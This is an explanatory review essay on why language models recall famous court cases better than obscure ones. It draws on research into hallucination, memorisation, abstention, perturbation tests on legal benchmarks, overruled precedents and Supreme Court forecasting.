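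Newer models have improved much faster than either study would suggest, although they were tested on different questions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on obscure facts for which sources give more than one answer. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, gave no verified answer to 81 percent of the questions, compared with 8.5 percent for the largest, with 397 billion.

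The closest parallel to case citations comes from Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored each reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, a formula with two inputs accounts for 60 percent of the variation in scores:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

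Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. By this formula, ten times as much literature on a topic helps about as much as doubling the size of the model.

Larger models also recalled less famous papers. The real papers that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 named had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o differed in the same way when they drafted legal documents. The prompt told the models to provide only the list, so the study can't show whether they would have declined to answer on obscure topics.

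The gap remained for the most obscure topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. However, the index that Smith and colleagues used lists only 32 works on school dropout in rural areas, so a model asked for ten had few correct answers to choose from. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores were almost uncorrelated with the size of the literature (0.02). Greater model size seems to have closed most of the gap for moderately obscure topics.

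In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examined whether models fail to store rare facts or store them but fail to retrieve them. They tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the fact. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions about the fact, and the model had to answer all four reliably.

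| Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Popular pages | Obscure pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6 | 63.3 |

The gap is 5 points in storage and 21 points in recall. When the model could reason before answering, the recall gap shrank to 12.5 points. Rewording the questions made no significant difference.

The test probably exaggerates the contrast between storage and recall, because a model passes the storage test if it succeeds in either of two attempts with about a hundred words of helpful context, but passes the recall test only if it answers all four questions. Still, the results suggest that a current model may be able to continue the text of an obscure opinion but fail a direct question about it. Wikipedia has no article on most court decisions, so models may store case law much less completely.

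*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that models assigning numerical codes to medical concepts invented codes only slightly more often for rare concepts than for common ones. This seems to contradict the link with frequency, but the researchers measured frequency in hospital discharge summaries, few of which are likely to be in any model's training data. A condition that is common in hospitals may have a code that seldom appears online.

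### How many exposures a fact needs

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on biographies of invented people so that they could control exactly how often each fact appeared. They measured how much the models learned in bits. One bit is enough to identify one of two equally likely options, so a page number between 1 and 1,000 takes about 10 bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

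Large models probably have enough room to store case citations. The *United States Reports* run to roughly 600 volumes of up to about 1,000 pages, so a citation takes about 19 bits. The 28,000 Supreme Court decisions in Katz and colleagues' data would need about 530,000 bits. At 1 bit per parameter, that is about 530,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

Competition from other text is a better explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture of one part useful biographies and seven parts junk text. The junk cut the amount of knowledge the models could store by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times. Almost all of a commercial model's training text has nothing to do with any particular case, so the same effect could easily make the model remember prominent cases better than obscure ones. The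 exact numbers probably don't apply to commercial models, because the models in the study were small and the biographies artificial.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that putting a marker like a website's name at the start of each useful passage reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A citation-filled opinion from a recognisable legal database may already carry such a marker, which would help models remember obscure cases.

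### Why some false answers are unavoidable

A mathematical argument shows that a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as an assistant, must give some false answers. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved the original version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to models that answer questions and can abstain.

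Suppose a model trains on 10,000 statements, each giving the page on which a case begins, drawn at random from a much larger body of legal writing. In this sample, 3,000 statements concern facts that appear only once. A method devised by Alan Turing uses this 30 percent share to estimate the chance that the next statement drawn will concern a fact missing from the sample. If new facts still appear often, many more must remain unseen. The model can only guess at the unseen facts, and with 1,000 possible pages, almost every guess is wrong. It should therefore give false answers to about 30 percent of questions drawn from the same source.

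The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

$$\text{error rate} \geq \frac{\text{facts seen once}}{N} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *N* is the number of training statements, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ measures miscalibration, which is roughly how far the model's confidence departs from the frequencies in its training text. With 10,000 statements, the third term is 0.90, so the right-hand side is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. The 30 percent is then an estimate, not a proven minimum. With 100 million statements, of which 30 million concern facts seen once, the third term shrinks to 0.015 and the guaranteed error rate is about 28 percent for a perfectly calibrated model.

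*N* counts every statement of a fact, including repeats. If the training text contained 10,000 distinct facts, of which 3,000 appeared once and 7,000 appeared ten times each, *N* would be 73,000, and the facts seen once would make up only about 4 percent of it.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors.
- Each question has one correct answer, and nothing else in the data helps to predict it.
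- Questions come up as often in use as they did in training. A test that samples obscure cases as often as famous ones, as Dahl and colleagues' did, should produce more errors.

The bound is also weak for a model with a large δ. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, so its δ would be large. Ordinary training on text prediction pushes δ towards zero.

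Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to about the share of facts seen only once. Such a model can get nearly everything it has seen right, and its unavoidable errors concern facts it never saw. The theorem therefore doesn't show that models get facts wrong because they saw them only once.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns facts that appear only once in training text, which limits how much of the difference in recall between prominent and obscure cases it can explain. Even the citation of Crain probably appears more than once in most models' training text, since later opinions and legal databases repeat it. Kalai and Vempala note that references to books and articles also usually appear more than once, so there is no statistical reason that a model must invent them. They suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause. The experiments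 on exposure and competing text are therefore more relevant to case citations than the theorem is.

### Page numbers and holdings

Page numbers fit the theorem's assumptions well, since nothing about the dispute in Plessy predicts that the opinion begins on page 537. Volume numbers fit less well because the volumes run in date order. Holdings fit worse still, because a model could often predict which side the Warren Court favoured given only that a case was from the 1960s and concerned a confession made without a lawyer. A holding also has many correct wordings, and its possible wrong versions are not equally plausible.

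The bound is weaker for questions with few possible answers, even when the answers are arbitrary. The table assumes 100 million training statements, 30 percent of them about facts seen once, and perfect calibration.

| Question | Possible wrong answers | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Page number | 999 | 28% |
| Author, from nine justices | 8 | 4% |
| Affirmed or reversed | 1 | none |

A weaker guarantee of error doesn't mean fewer errors in practice. GPT-4 often contradicted itself about central holdings. A model can fail to extract a rule from a long opinion or confuse the majority's reasoning with a dissent, and the theorem for arbitrary facts covers neither mistake.

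### Grading that rewards guesses

The further training that turns a base model into an assistant could teach it to abstain whenever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages abstaining. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a false answer or an abstention. A model with a 10 percent chance of getting a page number right would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

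"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a false answer. With a threshold of 90 percent, the penalty is 9 points. Guessing the page number with 10 percent confidence would then score an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 points, while abstaining would score zero.

This incentive should widen the gap in hallucinations between prominent and obscure cases. A model seldom needs to guess about Brown or Plessy, so rewarding guesses changes little there, but it leads the model to invent answers about obscure cases instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues proved their result about scores, but their claim that developers' pursuit of high scores keeps hallucinations common is a conjecture. They did not train matching models under the two grading schemes to compare them.

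### How a familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

Some models contain an internal signal for whether they recognise a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features. They sorted basketball players, films, songs and cities into known ones, about which the model could give at least two correct facts, and unknown ones, about which it gave none. One feature was active mostly on known names, such as Michael Jordan, and another mostly on unknown names, such as the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

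Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features while the model answered questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every question, and altering the model so it could not produce that feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to answer questions about. These interventions show that the features affect refusals, although the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

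Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic describes declining to answer as Claude's default behaviour. Features for familiar names suppress that default, sometimes even when the model lacks the fact that the user wants. The name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, can have this effect.

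Neither study examined court cases. If case names work the same way, a model might recognise Anders v. California well enough to answer a question about its facts, even though most of its training text about the case concerns the rule for abandoning an appeal.

### Whether half-familiar cases are the most dangerous

This mechanism leads to a surprising prediction. A hallucination requires the model to answer and to be wrong, so

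$$\text{hallucination rate} = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{wrong, if it answers})$$

As cases become less prominent, a model is more likely to be wrong about them but also more likely to abstain. If it still recognises the names of cases whose facts it can't recall, the hallucination rate rises at first and then falls. The figures in this table are invented to show the pattern.

| Case (%) | Answers | Correct when it answers | Hallucinations | Errors, including abstentions |
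|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Half-familiar | 90 | 30 | 63 | 73 |
| Obscure | 30 | 10 | 27 | 97 |
| Unknown | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

Errors rise steadily down the table, while hallucinations peak at the half-familiar case. A model that never abstained would show no peak.

The legal evidence is compatible with this prediction but doesn't establish it. GPT-4 gave fewer false citations for district court cases than for Supreme Court cases because it abstained more often on the district court cases. Most of the models behind Dahl and colleagues' downward-sloping prominence curve rarely abstained, so the curve was unlikely to show a peak. In *HalluHard*, models hallucinated more about obscure papers and artworks than about invented ones, which fits the lower half of the table.

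*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests how models respond to more than 60,000 invented terms and names assembled from pieces of real ones, including 725 legal terms such as "contempt bonis". A search of a text collection of more than 2 trillion tokens found none of them. Any answer other than an abstention counts as a hallucination. The six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the full benchmark hallucinated 16 percent of the time when asked whether a thing existed and 33 percent of the time when asked what it meant. Individual models averaged from 7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

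Jung and Gonen also compared invented names with real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated more strongly with those on rare concepts (0.755) than with those on common ones (0.322). They conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones. But the correlation shows only that combinations with more abstentions on invented concepts tend to have more on rare ones. Models could still abstain or give false answers at different rates on the two groups.

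The comparison also leaves out the range that matters most for the prediction. Rare concepts appeared at most 15 times in the text collection and common ones at least 500 times, and half-familiar names probably fall in between. Legal terms are missing too, because no real legal term was rare enough. Ferrando and colleagues likewise discarded half-familiar names. No published study appears to have measured hallucinations at every level of familiarity.

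Extra training in a subject evidently affects abstention differently across models and tests. SaulLM, a version of Mistral with extra legal training, hallucinated on 90 percent of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64 percent for its base model. Perhaps legal training made legal-sounding words seem familiar to the model, which made it abstain less. A biomedical version of Mistral also did worse than its base model on invented medical terms, but MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, hallucinated on 47 percent, compared with 90 percent for its base model. However, SaulLM abstained far more than Mistral on El Hamdani and colleagues' questions about real laws and cases, where the instructions allowed "I don't know".

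Factors other than familiarity with a name also influence whether a model invents an answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models with different kinds of questions about invented subjects and found that the kind of fact requested predicted the hallucination rate. A model might decline to give a case's page number but invent its holding.

A name's prominence can also prevent mistakes. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two scientists and made fewer errors when the wrong answer was the more famous one. One GPT setting erred on 8 percent of those questions and 14 percent of the others. A model that has learned a great deal about a famous scientist can presumably detect that the description doesn't fit. By the same reasoning, the risk of error in law lies with cases whose names a model has learned but whose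 details it hasn't.

### Other reasons famous cases are easier

Writers have described famous cases more often than obscure ones and in more varied ways, and the variety may matter as much as the frequency. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on a single biography of each invented person, repeated hundreds of times. The models learned the text almost perfectly but correctly answered only 9.7 percent of questions about people whose question-and-answer pairs they had not seen. When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent.

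Repetition alone worked best for birth dates, which came straight after the person's name. With a single biography of each person, models got 33 percent of birth dates right and did poorly on everything else. A case's citation also comes straight after its name, so repetition may be enough for a model to learn one, such as "163 U.S. 537". A holding can come anywhere in an opinion, and a model may need to see it restated several times before it can answer a question about the holding. Extra copies of an obscure opinion may not add repetition, because developers remove duplicates.

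Varied text about famous subjects can also help a model recall facts about obscure ones. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several biographies for only some of the people in the training data, accuracy also rose for the people who had just one. Good coverage of landmark cases might therefore teach a model how to retrieve facts about lesser-known ones, which would narrow the gap in recall between them.

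Prominent cases could also be easier to learn because they have clear summaries. An encyclopedia gives the holding of Miranda in a sentence, whereas a reader of an obscure opinion may have to extract the rule from thirty pages. Kandpal and colleagues found that people given the relevant text had no more trouble with rare facts than with common ones, but the questions had short answers such as names and places. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on holdings.

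Consistent descriptions may also help models remember a case. Textbooks describe Plessy in much the same way, while later courts may cite a minor decision for several unrelated points. But famous cases are not always described consistently. Scholars still argue about what Marbury decided, and descriptions of Roe written before and after Dobbs conflict on whether it is still law.

Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment can't separate these explanations, because deleting documents removes repetitions, paraphrases and summaries together. A direct test would train one copy of a model on extra duplicates of obscure opinions and another on an equal amount of newly written summaries of the same opinions. If variety matters more than repetition, the summaries should improve answers about holdings much more than the duplicates do, while both might improve recall of page numbers.

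## Removing names and changing details to separate recognition from reading

When a question includes text about a case, a model can answer by reading the text or by recognising the case and recalling what the court decided. A correct answer doesn't show which method the model used, so researchers use perturbation tests, which edit the text, to try to tell the two apart. Hiding the identity of the case without changing the right answer should hurt a model that relies on recognition but have little effect on one that reads. Changing a fact or rule that decides the outcome should lead a model that reads to change its answer, while one that relies on recognition should keep giving the old answer.

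Several studies have hidden the identity of real cases. Far fewer have changed a case's details so that the right answer is different, and none of those seems to concern a famous constitutional ruling.

### Choosing among five holdings

Most of the evidence comes from CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test made from American court opinions. Judges often follow a citation with a short note in brackets that states what the cited case held. CaseHOLD hides the note and gives the model the surrounding passage and five holdings. One comes from the hidden note, and the other four are similarly worded holdings from notes on other cases.

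In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, Arvin (2025) gave eight models a multiple-choice question about Coast Guard searches. The passage explains that the Coast Guard may stop an American vessel for a safety inspection without a warrant, and may search it more thoroughly if it has reasonable suspicion. It cites United States v. Wright-Barker for the second point. The correct option says that a reasonable suspicion requirement for searches on the high seas survives Fourth Amendment scrutiny. The wrong options include holdings on strip searches of prisoners and on forfeited property. All eight models answered correctly, but a reader who had never heard of Wright-Barker could easily have done the same.

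### Fictitious names and citations

Arvin then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the passages with invented case names and citations. In one passage, "In re Allstate" became "In re Nationwide", with a new volume and page number. The median rewrite changed about 10 percent of the text. GPT-4o's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the five answer positions, fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88 percent of its answers stayed the same.

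These figures limit how much the names can have mattered. If macro F1 is close to accuracy here, at most about 7 percent of answers went from right to wrong, because 12 percent of answers changed and the net loss was 1.6 points. Some of those probably changed only because small differences in wording can affect a model's answer.

In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) extended the test to six ordinary generative models and four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Demir drew 500 questions at random and kept the 406 whose rewrites passed an automatic check. Demir gave the models each question in four versions: the original, one with fictitious names and citations, one without the cited case's citation, and one with nothing but that citation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the ten models. Guessing would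 get 20 percent.

| Model | Original | Anonymised | Citation removed | Citation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 74.4 |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 90.1 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 71.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 75.6 | 50.0 |
| Mistral Small | 73.4 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 34.7 |

Anonymising the passage lowered all ten models' scores, by between 0.5 and 5.7 points, and removing the citation lowered them all by between 0.5 and 5.2. Gemini's 3.2-point drop from anonymising amounts to 13 of 406 questions. Names and citations probably help a little, although the rewriting may also have damaged some passages.

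A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) replaced only the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe". They found a name to replace in 24 of 30 CaseHOLD questions, and the replacement changed between 0 and 22 percent of the answers, depending on the model.

### Knowing a case without needing to

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 74.4 percent from the citation alone, which suggests that it recognizes many of the cases. Correcting for guessing lowers the score to 68 percent, and the share of cases it recognizes may be lower still because the citation itself contains clues. For example, "United States v." usually means a prosecution, and the year and court narrow the subject further.

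The options may also give away the answer. CaseHOLD's wrong options each resemble the right one, so the right one may be the option most like the others. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) reports that on another multiple-choice test, of professional law, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 55 percent right with the questions removed, when guessing would get 25 percent. Demir does not report how models do on CaseHOLD with only the options.

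A model that knows a case can still lose little accuracy when the name is removed, because the passage often leads to the same answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash could answer 79 percent of the questions without the citation, after correction for guessing. If its ability to use the passage were unrelated to its memory of the case, both would fail on only about 7 percent of questions (0.21 × 0.32), and it would score about 95 percent on the originals. It scored 88.7 percent, so memory helped less than expected on the questions where the passage was not enough.

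One possible reason is that difficult passages tend to cite obscure cases, which the model does not remember either. Another is that some questions have two defensible answers, so neither reading nor memory can settle them. Sorting the questions by how often courts have cited each case would help show which explanation is right.

### When the right holding is missing

Demir also tested whether models notice when the correct holding is missing, by replacing it with a similar holding from another case in 1,670 of CaseHOLD's 5,314 test questions. Every question also gained a sixth option, that none of the holdings was correct.

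When no holding was correct, the generative models still chose one in many questions, from 38 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86 percent for GPT-4o-mini. In one passage, a court cites In re Bernal as it declines to introduce a remedy that looks fairer to the appellant in hindsight. All six generative models chose a holding from a different case, about claims and remedies that a party had pursued too late.

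The decision models chose a holding in 30 to 61 percent of these questions. The most cautious of them, Jev, also rejected the right holding in 26 percent of the questions that contained it, compared with less than 8 percent for every generative model. In a pilot test, GPT-6 Luna gave its wrong choices an average confidence of 91 percent.

A model that recalled what In re Bernal held, or that checked each option carefully against the passage, should have chosen "none" more often. Many correct answers on the ordinary test may therefore come from picking the option closest in subject to the passage. This method still works when the names are changed, so a high score on anonymised passages shows that a model doesn't need to recognise the case, but it doesn't show that the model follows the court's reasoning.

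The figures may exaggerate the problem somewhat. The replacement holdings were real and similar to the originals, so a few may have fitted the passage well enough for a judge to have cited them. Demir also ran the generative models at their lowest reasoning settings, except for GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting.

### What a disguise leaves in place

Changing the names does not remove every clue. The rewritten passage that mentions "In re Nationwide" still gives the section numbers of the federal statute at issue and quotes a long sentence from In re Allstate word for word. A model that had memorised that sentence could recognise it despite the changed name.

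*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) disguised its cases more thoroughly. Models had almost certainly seen the original opinions, so the study used OpenAI's o1 to summarise 500 federal appeals cases in new words and change the names of people and companies. But the summaries had to keep the relevant facts, which can identify a case.

Removing names and changing details hides obscure cases better than famous ones. Without its names, Plessy is still about a passenger who broke a state law separating railway passengers by race, and many people would recognise it. Crain becomes an appeal by a defendant whose trial record shows no plea, which could describe many cases. Tests that use disguised cases therefore probably understate how much models rely on recognising famous ones. LegalCiteBench asked models to name disguised cases, but its scoring gave points for wrong answers,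 so it doesn't show how often the models named the right case.

Neither Arvin nor Demir splits the results by prominence. CaseHOLD draws on citations of all kinds, so landmark constitutional rulings are probably a small share of its cases. If they made up 5 percent and a model's accuracy on them fell by 30 points when the names changed, its overall score would fall by only 1.5 points, which is about the drop Arvin found. The results are therefore good evidence that models seldom need to recognise a typical case, but weak evidence about whether they rely on recognising landmark cases such as Brown or Miranda.

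### Changing the numbers in tax cases

Editing a case so that its correct answer changes can expose memorisation that disguising the case misses. In the clearest example, from tax law, *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) gave models short cases from a public set, along with the relevant statutes.

To estimate contamination, they asked models to pick out the original wording of a case from paraphrases. After they adjusted for guessing and for the models' preferences for certain answer positions, the lowest estimate was 90 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 25 percent for GPT-4o. They then changed the numbers in the cases, the statutes or both, and recalculated the right answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to yes-or-no questions that require calculation.

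| Model | Original | Case numbers changed | Statute numbers changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |

Paraphrasing had much less effect. On questions that required no calculation, no model lost more than 3 points when the wording changed and the answer stayed the same. If Kordjamshidi and colleagues had tested only paraphrases, they would have found little sign of memorisation.

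They conclude that contamination inflated the original scores. GPT-4o's result fits this, since it had the lowest contamination estimate and its score did not drop. But the altered questions may also be harder, because the false statements in some of them differ from the correct tax by only 1 to 5 percent. Memorisation alone also doesn't readily explain why Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored below GPT-4o when both sets of numbers changed.

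In another version of the test, the models only translated each case into a computer program, and separate software applied the rules. Gemini 3 Pro then scored between 96 and 98 percent on both the original and the altered questions. It could evidently read the altered cases, so its trouble was with applying the rules to the new numbers.

### Changing the decisive fact

No study seems to have changed the decisive fact in a famous constitutional case and checked whether models still give the famous answer. Miranda could be used for such a test. The Supreme Court threw out Ernesto Miranda's confession because the police had not told him that he could remain silent and have a lawyer present. In an altered version, the police would explain both rights before questioning him and he would agree to talk, so the confession should normally be admissible. A model that still excluded it would be repeating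 the famous result instead of applying the law to the changed facts.

*PROSE* (2026) describes a method for rewriting criminal cases so that the charge fails, for instance because the defendant acted in self-defence. A language model works the new facts into the original story and may not use phrases that reveal the answer, such as "not guilty". It then reviews each rewritten case and corrects it if necessary. The same method could produce altered versions of famous and obscure constitutional cases, and comparing a model's answers on them would show whether it is more likely to keep giving the original answer when the case is famous.

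Sadhu and colleagues describe FACET, a study that changed the facts of American injury cases and checked whether models updated their account of which factors mattered. The models did so for moderately well-established factors but not for the most firmly established ones. This evidence is indirect, because FACET concerns standard factors in injury law rather than the prominence of particular cases.

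Sadhu and colleagues kept the facts fixed and changed the legal question. In one experiment, they asked models whether a confidentiality agreement imposed one obligation and then whether it imposed another. For the twelve agreements where the right answers differed, the models changed their answer only 50 to 67 percent of the time. In the other pairs, at least one answer was wrong. These contracts were not famous, so a model can repeat an answer for reasons unrelated to fame.

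### Overruled precedents

When the Supreme Court overrules a famous decision, the training data may still contain decades of text that treats it as good law, so a model could go on giving the old rule. The main study of overruling, *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025), gave models the full text of Supreme Court opinions that had overruled earlier ones and asked which case each had overruled. This doesn't directly test whether models still give the old rule. The 236 questions cover decisions from 1810 to 2025.

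Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 71 percent. One question concerned Garland v. Washington, the 1914 decision that overruled Crain. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answered "Miles v. Graham", a case that the opinion never mentions and that the Court did not decide until 1925.

When Zhang and colleagues instead named both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed only 100 of the 236 relationships and usually answered "unknown" to the rest. It had correctly named the overruled case in 173 of the open questions, so it failed to confirm at least 73 relationships it had identified. The form of the question affected the scores as much as the difficulty of the opinions did.

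GPT-5's accuracy on the open questions was 82 percent for overruling decisions since 1954, 54 percent for those from 1882 to 1953, and 35 percent for earlier ones, though the earliest group has only 17 questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on older cases to old-fashioned legal language and training data skewed towards modern law. Recent overrulings are probably also better known, so GPT-5 may have remembered some of them. Asking the same questions without the opinions would show how much memory contributed.

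Other tests don't show whether a model still relies on an old rule either. *LegalBench* (2023) tests only whether a model can tell if a given sentence overrules an earlier case. Dahl and colleagues asked in what year the Court had overruled a case, so the question itself revealed that the case was no longer good law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) notes that audits of AI legal research tools have found answers based on overruled standards, but it does not report how common they are.

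A better test would describe a dispute without mentioning any case and check whether the model applies the old rule or the current one. The result could depend on how prominent both decisions are. Most models trained since 2022 have presumably read a great deal about Dobbs, so they may rarely present Roe as current law. The risk of an outdated answer should be greatest when the overruled case is famous and the decision that overruled it is obscure.

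### When memory and the supplied text disagree

PARCEL, a test in *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), offers some evidence that models rely on memory even when given the text. It contains 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. Given the full opinion, a model has to classify each claim as supported, contradicted or neither.

Seven models scored between 81 and 97 percent. On average, they wrongly accepted 4 percent of the claims the opinion contradicted and 15 percent of those it did not address. They did worst on claims that added a relevant precedent missing from the opinion, with an average accuracy of 72 percent.

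Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong and found that models often accepted statements that were true in general but missing from the opinion. One such claim was that the defendant left the scene of an accident that had injured someone. The opinion gives only the number of the traffic law he violated, but that law prohibits leaving the scene of such an accident, so many lawyers would call the claim supported. A model that accepts it is adding background knowledge to the text rather than contradicting it.

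In an example from *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a legal brief argues that courts may review how states draw congressional districts, and quotes Wesberry v. Sanders, the landmark 1964 ruling behind "one person, one vote". The researchers replaced the citation with one to a later voting rights case, which does not contain the quotation. The model read the later opinion and still judged the citation correct. This single example can't show whether the model did so because it knew the principle was good law or because it noticed only that both cases concerned voting.

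Molfetta and colleagues found that supplied text can also override what a model recalls. They wrote 1,127 four-option questions about how pieces of European Union legislation affect one another. Models answered from memory, then with the relevant documents, and then with altered versions that suggested a wrong answer. The instructions allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

| Correct answers (%) | From memory | With true documents | With altered documents |
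|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |

With the altered documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B scored well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the text must have led them to wrong answers. Molfetta and colleagues regard this as excessive trust in apparent authority. But the result is encouraging for a test of reading, because the models followed the text even when they had otherwise been able to give the correct answer.

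Misleading text might sway a model less when a fact is better known, but the study gives mixed evidence. GPT-OSS 120B answered more questions correctly from memory on a medical test, 84 percent, and still got 55 percent right when given misleading text. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 87 percent correctly from memory on the same test but fell to 19 percent with misleading text. Most of the European legislation is also far more obscure than a landmark ruling.

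The two sets of results are compatible if models fill gaps in a text from memory but usually rely on what it states outright. In that case, a model might follow an altered version of Miranda which states that the police gave the warnings. If the altered version left out any mention of warnings, the model might answer from memory that the police gave none. A test on famous cases should therefore include both altered facts and omitted ones.

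## Undecided cases and invented facts

Researchers can rule out recall of a case's outcome by testing models on cases decided after the training cutoff, or on invented disputes. A model may still remember similar cases, commentary on the legal question and, for real cases, the lower courts' opinions.

Models have more background knowledge of some undecided cases than others. In Learning Resources v. Trump, the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's worldwide tariffs in 2026. GPT-5's training data end in September 2024 (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026, *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*), so they contain nothing about those tariffs. They almost certainly contain a great deal about Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer, the landmark 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Other disputes spend years in the lower courts, and by the time the Supreme Court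 hears them, a model's training data may include the opinion under review, its dissent and articles predicting a reversal. Prominent disputes attract more of this writing, so models' background knowledge of undecided cases probably increases with prominence too.

### Forecasting a Supreme Court term

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 on every argued merits case from the Supreme Court's October Term 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated their ability. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices' votes came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the particular case.

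In Learning Resources, the president lost 6–3, with Justice Gorsuch voting against him and Justice Kavanaugh for him. A forecaster who expected all six Republican appointees to side with the president and all three Democratic appointees to oppose him would have named the wrong winner but called six of the nine votes correctly.

The same habit can produce a respectable score over a whole term. The table shows a hypothetical term of 50 cases in which a forecaster always predicts that the six Republican appointees will outvote the three Democratic ones.

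| How the justices divide | Cases | Winner correct? | Votes correct per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine for the conservative side | 10 | yes | 6 |
| All nine for the liberal side | 10 | no | 3 |
| Six Republican appointees against three Democratic ones | 20 | yes | 9 |
| Three Democratic and three Republican appointees against the other three | 10 | no | 6 |

The forecaster predicts 330 of 450 votes correctly, or 73 percent, but it predicts the winner correctly in only 60 percent of cases and every vote in 40 percent. The only information it needs about a case is which side conservatives would favour.

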